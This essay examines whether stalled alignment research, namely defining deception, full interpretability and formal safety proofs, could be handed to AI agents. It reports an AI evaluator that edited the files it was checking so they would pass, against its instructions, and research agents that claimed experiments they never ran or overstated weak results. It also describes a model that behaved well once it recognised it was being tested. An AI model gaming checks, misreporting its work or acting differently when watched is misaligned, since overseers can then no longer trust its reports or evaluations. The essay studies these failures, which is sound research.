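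For some alignment questions no such experiment is safe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while a petri dish test is safe but may mislead. Someone training an AI to make money can move gradually from a virtual trading account to a real one, but nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence and adjust its training after the catastrophe. If the safe tests are poor substitutes, extra labour produces more proposed solutions but no better way to choose among them. It could still help indirectly, since AI systems could run many experiments on ways of improving human judgement. Carlsmith puts much of his hope in this, though he says how far such methods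 will go is an open question.

Finally, the goal may be impossible. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions*, a forum post whose author claims only low confidence, suggests that "cooperation" and "human values" may have no exact mathematical definition, and that a definition that suits one setting may fail in another. Labour can sometimes show that a goal is impossible, as nineteenth-century mathematicians did for trisecting every angle with ruler and compass, but their goal was exact. When the goal is vague, people may keep failing and find it hard to tell whether it is impossible or needs a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

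### A problem that did wait for machines

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but the Royal Society took about ten years to realise that it was wrong, as Gonthier recounts in *Formal Proof*.

Mathematicians kept Kempe's strategy despite his mistake. If some maps need five colours, one of them must be the smallest. Kempe had shown that every suitably tidied map contains a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Appel and Haken, who eventually proved the theorem, call a set of arrangements "unavoidable" if every such map contains at least one of them. An arrangement is "reducible" if any map that contains it and needs five colours leads to a smaller map that also needs five, so the smallest five-colour map can't contain a reducible arrangement. If every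 arrangement in an unavoidable set is reducible, no map needs five colours. Kempe's argument failed for the country with five neighbours, and later mathematicians had to replace that arrangement with many larger ones.

George Birkhoff built a general theory of reducibility in the early 1900s. According to Theorem of the Day, a website on mathematical results, Heinrich Heesch's "discharging method" of 1969 let mathematicians use computers to certify very large unavoidable sets.

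After that, the remaining work was mostly checking. To show that an arrangement is reducible, a person or computer works through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. A ring of *n* countries has 3ⁿ + 3(−1)ⁿ colourings, which is 732 for six countries and 4,782,972 for fourteen. Many differ only in which colour is which, and Bellenot shows in *Color My World* that leaving out those repeats divides the number by about 24. A ring of fourteen still has roughly 199,000. A person checking one colouring a minute would need more than 400 eight-hour days for that arrangement, and Appel and Haken's first proof had about 2,000 arrangements. They finished it in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computing.

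The four colour problem was open for 124 years, but a lack of computing power held it up only towards the end. In 1890 even a fast computer would probably have been of little use, because nobody knew what it should check. A mathematician who decided then to leave the problem to machines would have been relying on later mathematicians, such as Birkhoff and Heesch, to work that out.

Computers also answered only part of what mathematicians wanted to know about the four colour theorem. Gonthier's *The Four Colour Theorem* describes a version of the proof in which people need to review only the statement of the theorem, and a general-purpose proof checker called Coq verifies the other 99.8%, so there is little room left to doubt that the theorem is true. But none of the proofs lets a reader see why four colours are enough, as Cook points out in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*. Steinberger's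 *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) simplified the reasoning but needed more computer time, and fifty years of faster computers have still not produced an explanation.

Defining deceptive alignment is a different kind of problem. Africa wants a definition precise enough that somebody could write a test from it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. Until researchers have one, they have no question as precise as Guthrie's. Even a million hours of computing would not help verify a definition, because nobody can yet list the cases it has to cover or say what would settle each one.

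### Sorting research by how people check it

Whether a research direction is more like the four-colour problem or the undefined one depends largely on how people check results, and Carlsmith sorts research on this basis. "Number-go-up" research has an exact measure, and a result is good if it improves that measure. Developers do this kind of research when they train a model to predict text more accurately, and alignment researchers do it when they try to reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks.

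In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was sound, whether an explanation fits the other data and what it predicts. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science, because people are good at checking proofs, and also much of experimental alignment research. One of his examples is the finding that training a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it.

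Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that neither experiment nor proof can settle by the time people have to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are the standard examples. Examples in alignment include attempts to define agency, methods for supervising systems that don't exist yet, and overall arguments that a system is safe. The term describes how work can be checked, not the kind of thinking involved. He does not count relativity as conceptual research, since physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

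Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science and more worried about conceptual research, where people have a weak record of reaching agreement. Experts already disagree about which alignment research is good, so whether an AI is as good as the top experts depends on whom one asks. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought he underrated how much normal science itself depends on conceptual progress. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Collecting more numbers wouldn't by itself show which one is the right answer to the question.

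Leike divides tasks into crisp and fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts agree on whether someone has succeeded. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have unclear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. Fuzziness alone doesn't prevent automation. People can't state exact rules for whether a photograph shows a bus, but they judge it reliably, so they can train a model to do it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore single out hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They also point out that tasks that look crisp contain many small judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. Leike wrote in April 2026 that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes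 research taste to evaluate.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides alignment work by purpose. Empirical alignment research uses experiments and takes some notion of the aim as given. Conceptual alignment research clarifies the aim, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. He likens empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

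His point about measures matters most for stalled directions. The people who run alignment experiments usually design the measures too, and he says this is often the hardest part of their work. He classes it as conceptual research because AI could quite easily take over the rest of the experimental work without taking over this part. So a direction can look like number-go-up research even though nobody has done the conceptual work of choosing the number. Agents could then keep raising the score on a bad measure without bringing the goal any closer.

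Cotton-Barratt sees little reason to hurry the automation of experiments, since it needs nearly the same abilities as capabilities research and will happen anyway. If experiments are likely to become easy to run, it is more urgent to specify what they should measure.

### Tests that people can run now

**Does extra labour already bring progress?** If results arrive faster when a team adds people or agents, the team was probably short of labour. By contrast, Africa reports that Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, went slowly even with very strong teams and access to automation. The researchers ran into obstacles that were hard to foresee, such as juries whose members judged too much alike, and they needed benchmarks and datasets to improve against. This is fairly weak evidence because it is an outsider's account, but it suggests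 that the work was held back more by a missing tool or measure than by a shortage of workers.

**Is there a measure that experts accept?** Leike lists several areas of alignment that now have a measure. When a weak model supervises a stronger one, researchers can calculate how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best they have recovered. For models in public use, one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour while another judges the result. Agents can work on improving either score. However, people can calculate a score without agreeing that it captures what they care about. Leike calls the misbehaviour measure very imperfect, though the best available.

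Researchers can test whether people would recognise a correct answer by using problems whose answers are already known. Carlsmith suggests taking a specialised result that an AI has not seen in training and testing whether non-specialists can reach it with the AI's help. Researchers could also plant errors in a philosophical argument and see whether people who missed them unaided find them with help. If the help makes no difference, more arguments won't either. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike repeated his view that research is easier to judge than to produce. That may be true on average, but the mistake in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem went unnoticed for about a decade, even though mathematics has unusually exact standards.

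**Did earlier gains in AI lead to progress on the problem?** Benchmark scores are a poor guide to this because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark. *Benchmarking real work*, a forum post, points out that such tasks also make good training material. Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 trying to supervise AI better on hard fuzzy tasks. Leike says that they made little progress, in a year when Claude took over much of the routine work around them. He doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had correct answers happen not to benefit from longer reasoning. If he is right, they lacked suitable test material, which people could collect, but otherwise the difficulty is more fundamental.

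The pattern across the four tests says more than any one of them:

| Cause of the stall | Extra labour | Accepted measure | Correct answer recognisable | Earlier AI gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few hands | Brings progress | Usually | Yes | Helped |
| Missing tool | Helps little until the tool exists | Often | Usually | Helped only if they supplied the tool |
| Missing concept or measure | Brings more results but no clear advance | No | Not yet | Helped with the work around the problem |
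| No way to recognise a right answer | Brings more proposals | Only doubtful substitutes | No | Hard to tell |
| Unreachable goal | May bring a proof of impossibility | Possibly | Only if the goal is exact | No help towards the goal |

A large research direction rarely fits a single category. Some parts of interpretability and formal specification lack only labour, while others lack a definition, so it makes more sense to test each part than to ask whether the whole direction is "ready for AI".

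### What would count against waiting?

Anyone can say that AI will make a failed research direction work. The claim is as compatible with ten years of failure as with one, and whenever a new model disappoints, people who believe the claim can wait for the next model. The same could be said of problems that have no solution, such as building a perpetual motion machine.

This objection defeats the bare claim that a stalled problem is waiting for AI labour. It is weaker against someone who also says what caused the stall, what AI would do about it and roughly when. In 1970 a mathematician could have said that there was a method for solving the four-colour problem, that the obstacle was computing time, and that a machine able to check a couple of thousand arrangements would settle it. That forecast could have failed, because the arrangements might have been too large for any computer of the time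 or the search might have found no suitable set.

A forecast for an alignment problem can fail in similar ways. Suppose a team defers a direction because it needs more experiments than people can run. If AI systems soon run experiments of that kind in neighbouring directions, but a serious trial on the deferred one makes no progress, the team was wrong about why the direction had stalled. A team waiting for AI to supply a definition should lose confidence if each new candidate fails as soon as someone applies it outside the setting it came from, or if experts still can't agree which candidate is best after trying AI help with judging. If the goal is exact, an impossibility proof would show that AI labour can't achieve it either. If the forecast date passes and the team only chooses a later one, it has in practice abandoned the direction.

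Evidence could also turn out to favour waiting more than expected. Africa's forecast for formalisation runs to about September 2027. If experts are by then regularly adopting definitions that AI systems both proposed and selected, his forecast will have been too pessimistic. He says the biggest boost would come from new ways to check alignment claims, such as tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a proposed definition. With such methods, he would expect AI to take over formalisation sooner.

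These checks work worst for problems where nobody can recognise a right answer. AI systems might produce a steady flow of plausible results, and people could wrongly believe that the stall had ended. Anyone who defers such a problem needs a better way to judge answers before they can test the forecast.

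## Could AI researchers revive the attempt to understand large models in full?

Researchers who try to understand a language model in full usually start from its features, patterns in its internal activity that each represent something recognisable, such as French text or a person's name. They then trace how the network's components compute those features and pass them on. The components that together produce one behaviour are called a circuit. A full account would have to cover every behaviour and show that whatever it leaves out makes no difference. An explanation of 95% of a model does little to rule out hidden deception if the deception could be in the other 5%.

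In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described where this work had slowed. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Sparse autoencoders separate many of these features but reproduce the model's activity only approximately, and the team sees no sign that the error will go away. Larger autoencoders find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so that error contains unexplained structure.

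Experiments on a network are also hard to interpret. When researchers switch off a component, other components may take over part of its work, making it look less important than it is. Newer models write long chains of reasoning, choose their words partly at random and use outside tools. An explanation of how such a model produces one word therefore covers very little of what it does in a long task.

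AI agents would help with slow work that they could divide among themselves, such as labelling millions of features. But separating features cleanly, or getting a clear result from a network that repairs itself, requires a better method. This research seems to have stalled mainly for lack of tools and measures.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its aims

The team changed its aims partly because sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks, and partly because it concluded that it had been measuring the wrong thing. Nanda announced the change in December 2025. For months the team had improved how accurately an autoencoder reproduces a model's activity while using few features at a time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the week of the announcement, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. Lower error was better, but nobody could say how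 low it had to be or what it would allow researchers to do.

The DeepMind team now ties its projects to proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that should track progress towards a goal for future ones. Its main example comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and unexpectedly found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did this while understanding little of the rest of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the pair of prompts. The subtraction could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, but the DeepMind team doubts that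 it did.

Nanda and his colleagues call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and cannot rule out that it would succeed with enough time and investment. But they argue that an additional researcher will probably achieve more on concrete tasks, and that ambitious work should also have to show results on such tasks. For problems where today's models are a poor stand-in for the future models that matter, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends waiting until models have advanced.

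One commenter objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, let alone promised results within ten years. The team had already accepted part of this objection. It thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they find that work the most appealing.

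### The case for continuing

Within days, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published a personal reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the programmer can hold a false assumption for a long time. A proper debugger exposes several at once. People who understand why a safety method works are also more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from today's.

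The author's main evidence of progress is that explanations have become much simpler. In 2022 researchers explained how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit has more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the layers that process information within each word's position. OpenAI's newer circuits explain roughly as complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day. However, OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 team explained an existing one. The author guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

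Some readers doubted the goal itself. One commenter argued that to be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to know that no structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, and that the network has too much detail for anyone to know this. If researchers settle for a more reliable answer instead, their work is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic kind.

Another commenter defended the ambitious work on grounds close to deferral. They argued that a direction should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour, and that work done now might prepare for that. They also worried that if developers optimise a model against the warnings from a partial method, the model will learn to hide what the method detects, whereas full understanding might be harder to evade.

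Both camps want some ambitious work to continue. They disagree about how many people should do it now, which depends partly on how much of it agents can take over.

### What agents can already do

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-layer network that reads a row of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction so far that are "x". For the letters c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. Explaining this network means finding the components that produce its output, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions by intervening in the network. A plausible description is that a component in the first layer marks whether each letter is an "x" and one in the second layer averages the marks so far.

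**Finding the components.** Programs can do most of this work because they can score the results. They remove connections and keep those whose removal changes the model's behaviour. Researchers had automated this on small models by 2023, but the method needs carefully matched pairs of inputs. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, researchers have kept to a few standard tasks because these pairs are hard to make. The toolkit turns ordinary question-and-answer data into suitable tasks and works on models with billions of parameters.

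*S^3martCirc* (2026) combines the search with labelling. On GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, it did better than earlier methods at recovering circuits that people had already verified. But it uses only two broad labels, and it may label the same component differently in different tasks. Explaining a whole model would require reconciling those labels.

In 2023 OpenAI researchers showed a language model the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and asked it what the neuron responded to. Descriptions written in a single pass like this are often too broad. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that revises them. For each description, the agent writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and looks for where the description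 fails. One feature's original description mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed informal French, which the agent found was the main thing the feature responds to.

A revised description ranked above the original for 64% of 1,600 features when the agent ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, because the agent could make up to four revisions and only one had to beat the original. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time by chance. The seven measures that decided the ranking were also the ones the agent was trying to improve.

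Khan and colleagues tested their agent's descriptions on 84 small networks that other researchers had built from known programs, so they could work out the true role of each of the 163 components. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, designs an intervention to test the proposal, and tries again if the test fails. They also ran it on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

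| Model behind the agent | Correct role label | Correct account of the network's task | Code that ran without error | Llama components fully correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | not tested |

The agents did much better than the 44% they would have scored by always choosing the most common of the five possible labels. The three strongest models also formed hypotheses that nearly always fitted what they had observed, but testing was the weak point. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests but often failed to write code that ran. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at working out what the small networks did, but it got seven of the ten Llama components wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it.

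Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It intervened in the network in only 15 of 31 cases, relied on observation in 12, and guessed the task from examples without loading the network in four. Yet it identified the task as often as the agent that had to run tests, so scoring only the final answers would not have revealed the difference in method.

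Better models will presumably write code that fails less often, but it is less clear that they will run a causal test unless required to.

### Could agents invent better methods?

All these agents apply methods that people devised, and people have already found those methods inadequate for full understanding. One alignment researcher has argued in detail that AI will probably also automate the invention of new ones. The argument depends on checking a method automatically, without anyone having to judge its explanations. The proposed procedure is roughly this:

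1. An agent invents an interpretability method, applies it to a model and stores the results.
2. A second agent answers questions about the model's behaviour, once with those results and once without.
3. A program scores how much the results improve the answers or reduce the computing needed to reach them.
4. Training rewards the first agent for a higher score, and the cycle repeats.

The scored questions differ from the ones the first agent practised on, so it has to find something generally true of the model. They should take a lot of computation to answer by running the model repeatedly, but little to check. For instance, one could ask which new training example would improve the model most, or how well the model would do with the best possible prompt. The researcher thinks that roughly 25 kinds of question would be enough, and excludes any that another AI would have to mark, since agents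 would learn that AI's biases instead of facts about the model. The argument does not extend to conceptual problems in alignment, where nobody can specify in advance how to score an answer.

The researcher expects inventing new approaches to require AI that can handle tasks that would take a person 40 to 1,000 hours, or between a week and about six months of work. The researcher put this between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence, assuming that task lengths double every 100 to 250 days. If METR's figure of at least 16 hours in May 2026 doubles every four months, it will pass 40 hours in about October 2026 and 1,000 hours in about May 2028. If it doubles every 250 days, it won't reach 1,000 hours until mid-2030.

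METR's tasks are much easier to mark than a new approach to interpretability, so the lower end of the range probably tells us little.

Even if the automation works, the researcher gives only a 5% chance that it will lead to a full translation of a network into concepts that people use. The researcher gives 35% to methods that explain a large part of a model's performance, 25% to a collection of specialised tools that give no general insight, 15% to methods that never look inside the model doing better on every score, and 20% to some other outcome. These are one person's guesses, but they come from someone arguing for automation. They support leaving a lot of interpretability research to AI, but give much less support to postponing full understanding in the expectation that AI will deliver it.

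### Defining a good explanation

The proposed procedure scores explanations only by their usefulness, which avoids having to define what an explanation is. Jenner suggested a more direct approach, in which people define a good explanation and let AI search for ones that meet the definition. Causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research proposed in 2022, is one such definition.

To use it, researchers first state which differences between inputs matter to each component according to their explanation. They then replace a component's activity with its activity on a different input that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The explanation does well if the model performs as before.

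Suppose someone claims that the first-layer component in the letter network detects only whether a letter is "x". Swapping its activity on "c" with its activity on "a" should then leave the output for c, x, a at 0, 1/2, 1/3. Causal abstraction, a related approach, also tests replacements that should change the output. If researchers replace the activity on "c" with the activity on "x", the output should become 1, 1, 2/3, as though the row had begun with "x". Any other result would be evidence against the explanation.

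Researchers can turn the effect into a score. Suppose a model has a prediction error of 2, compared with 4 when it gets no useful information from its input, and the replacements raise its error to 2.5. The explanation then accounts for (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2), or 75%, of the model's performance. Once people agree on a score like this, agents can generate thousands of explanations and keep the best ones without somebody having to read and judge each one.

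A high score alone doesn't make an explanation useful, though. An explanation in which every difference matters to every component allows no replacements, so the model keeps its full performance, but nobody learns anything. People also have to decide how simple an explanation must be, perhaps by counting its parts, and how much performance to give up for simplicity, which depends on what they want to know. A developer tracing a common error might accept an explanation that accounts for 75% of performance, while someone looking for rare deception could not accept even 99%.

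A standard can also be too strict. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the strictest measures anyone has thought of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero. An agent that gets zero for every attempt cannot tell which came closest. Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and the paper calls for the field to move gradually to stricter ones. If AI agents are to search for better techniques, people need to give them a series of measures that get stricter slowly enough for the agents to make progress, but still lead towards full understanding.

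### Does a higher score still mean more understanding?

When people optimise a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted from it (Goodhart's law), and Nanda's team warns that this applies to proxy tasks. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss every lie told without that phrase. Agents can try far more variations than people can, so they are more likely to find such shortcuts.

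Agreement with human experts may also be an unreliable way to judge an AI's explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already explained. The agent often matched the published accounts, but so did Claude when it read a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Claude could also recite the components of the Mary-and-John circuit from memory. Mixing scrambled results into the experimental ones made little difference until the scrambled share passed 70%, after which accuracy fell substantially. Claude was evidently using the experiments, but memory may have helped when the results were only partly scrambled.

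The human answers were not fully reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases across 150 passages. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks.

They propose a score that needs no human answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the score tests an agent's groups of similar heads by swapping weights within them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 across five tasks. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. On every task, the agent did better than chance and worse than the experts. The check is useful because it depends on the model itself, but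 it shows only whether heads belong together. An agent could group them correctly and still misdescribe what they do.

Testing agents on questions they have not practised on offers more protection, since a shortcut that works only on the practice questions will fail. But new questions of the same kind share the same gaps. The researcher who proposed training agents this way notes that if every practice question concerns short inputs, nothing rewards a method for finding a goal that a scheming model pursues over a period ten times as long. The score could keep rising while the method remained useless for detecting scheming, the problem that most worries safety researchers.

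Even a method that passed every test might only predict what a model will do, without helping people understand why. A reliable prediction is enough for some purposes, such as checking whether a model will leak passwords. But to judge whether the model will stay safe in untested conditions, a safety team needs some reason to think the prediction will still hold.

### Checking the agents' work

Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, called the field a "dream problem" for research agents, because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test many of the claims. He argued that agents could already run the experiments and that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing and trusting them. His group's answer is another agent, MechEvalAgent, which examines a study's code and data as well as its written report. It checks three things:

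- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether repeating the work gives the same results.
- **Generalisability:** whether the findings hold for new data, another model or a related task.

Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove part of a model to see what changes, when their code contained none. Others claimed to have tested for causation but had used a check that could not show it. In one case the "validation" only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list.

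In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tried the evaluator on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were agents' attempts to replicate published work, ten were agents' answers to open questions, and ten were human researchers' code repositories. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. In one replication, the agent declared that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent measured its result on only the first 20 examples and did not say so. The human researchers' repositories had problems too, including missing code for reported experiments.

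Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the experts had missed. Most of the extra failures concerned reproducibility and generalisability, which take people longest to check. When the evaluator could not run code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%, so reading a report is a poor substitute for repeating the work. However, only one expert reviewed each study, and the three experts were also authors of the paper.

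The experts took an average of 2.2 hours to check each study. A single reviewer would need more than a year to check a thousand studies at that rate, so an automatic evaluator is attractive. But in early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to the files, and stricter prompts nearly stopped the problem. It also tended to play down negative evidence in ambiguous cases. Tan said his group did not yet know how to evaluate the evaluator.

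## Could AI researchers write and prove formal safety specifications?

Some researchers try to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Engineers already do this in some narrow settings, for instance by proving a limit on the probability that a robot will collide with something. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed doing the same for advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, were among the co-authors.

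They thought testing alone could never give enough assurance. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A test covers only the inputs somebody tries, while a proof can cover every possible input, including the ones an attacker would look for.

### A model, a specification and a proof

Suppose an AI system runs a power grid. To guarantee its safety, engineers first need a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid responds to the system's actions. The model has to include the weather, changes in demand and equipment failures, and how uncertain each of these is. They also need a specification of what is acceptable, such as "the chance of a blackout on any given day is below one in a million". Finally, they need a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows, and a program called a verifier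 to check the proof. If nobody can find a complete proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure can take its place.

All of this took a lot of expert labour. Engineers can write a world model by hand when they know or control the setting, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for a system that deals directly with human users, an economy or an ecosystem. Specifications are routine for a controller with one job but get harder to write as a system's tasks become more varied. Even simple properties of ordinary software took a lot of work to prove.

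Formal verification can be worth the effort. The US defence research agency DARPA's HACMS programme put formally verified components on real machines, including a manned helicopter. One was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). The components held up under sustained attack by expert testers, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme. But the effort needed for the proofs grew steeply with system size, which kept the method out of most software.

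Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this labour, starting with the proofs. Finding a proof is far harder than checking one. A proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people have written and can read, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof.

One proposal is to build a specialised system for this. One model would translate statements from mathematical papers into a formal language, another would try to prove them, and each success would provide training data for both. The system would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, and could act only by sending proofs to a checker. It might therefore reach nearly expert level without learning enough about the outside world to be dangerous.

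### How good has AI become at proof?

In March 2026 Africa reported that the best model scored 37.5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that might each take a mathematician a week. The best score a few months earlier was about 10%. He tentatively estimated that AI would take over well-defined mathematical work 6 to 12 months later than machine-learning experiments. By October, OpenAI's models scored too close to the maximum on the company's existing mathematics benchmarks to show further improvement, so OpenAI began testing them on unsolved problems.

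OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, reported new results on ten open problems, in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments, and the computation would have cost a customer about $2,000 in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

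Experts who read the manuscripts were less impressed with two of the most exciting results. They found that these results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported. OpenAI had initially said that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Checking a proof in Lean does not establish that the result is new.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and form 372 families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours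 of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to Scientific American, as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

Most of the proofs do not seem to have Lean versions. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A computer check of the argument would catch that sort of error. When OpenAI published the manuscripts, nobody outside the company had verified its claims.

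OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models that other researchers cannot use.

Even with these reservations, AI has gone well beyond what Dalrymple and colleagues could show in 2024, which was early demonstrations of parts of their system. This progress came from a general model, Astra, without the isolation that was supposed to make an AI mathematician safe. An untrusted system can still supply proofs, since the checker's result does not depend on who wrote them, but people need other safeguards against whatever else such a system might do.

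Mathematics is also a favourable case because mathematicians usually agree on a statement before anyone proves it, as they did with the four colour theorem. Software rarely comes with such a statement. Ammann cites a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proving that a program of that size is correct first requires someone to define exactly what "correct" means for it.

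Sometimes an older program can stand in for a written specification. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss translating code from C into Rust, where the specification is that both programs do the same thing. This works well if the old program is correct, but a verified translation will reproduce any mistakes in it unless somebody works out what the original programmer intended.

### What a proof leaves open

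Suppose somebody asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and for a proof that the program works. Their specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. The AI system supplies a useless program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, along with a correct proof that the program meets the specification. The program meets it because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

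The specification lacks a clause requiring the output to contain the input's items. If the clause required only that every number in the input appear in the output, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 or 1, 2, 3. The clause must require each number to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input, so that the only acceptable answer is 1, 3, 3.

Together, the two clauses allow exactly one output for every list of numbers, so no third clause about the result is needed. The user may still care how long the program takes or whether it sends a copy of the list to somebody else, and those requirements need their own clauses.

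An ordinary test would have caught the empty list, because anyone who runs the program on 3, 1, 2 will see that the answer is wrong. Proofs cover inputs that nobody thought to test, but tests can reveal that the specification itself is wrong, so a careful programmer would use both.

AI systems can help find clauses missing from a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two candidates disagree. For example, one specification for a sorting program might require the output to be "in order", and another "in order, with the same items". An AI system could quickly point out that only the first lets the program return an empty list when its input has items. A person then has to decide which specification is right, which is easy for a sorting program.

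### Why "no serious harm" is harder to specify

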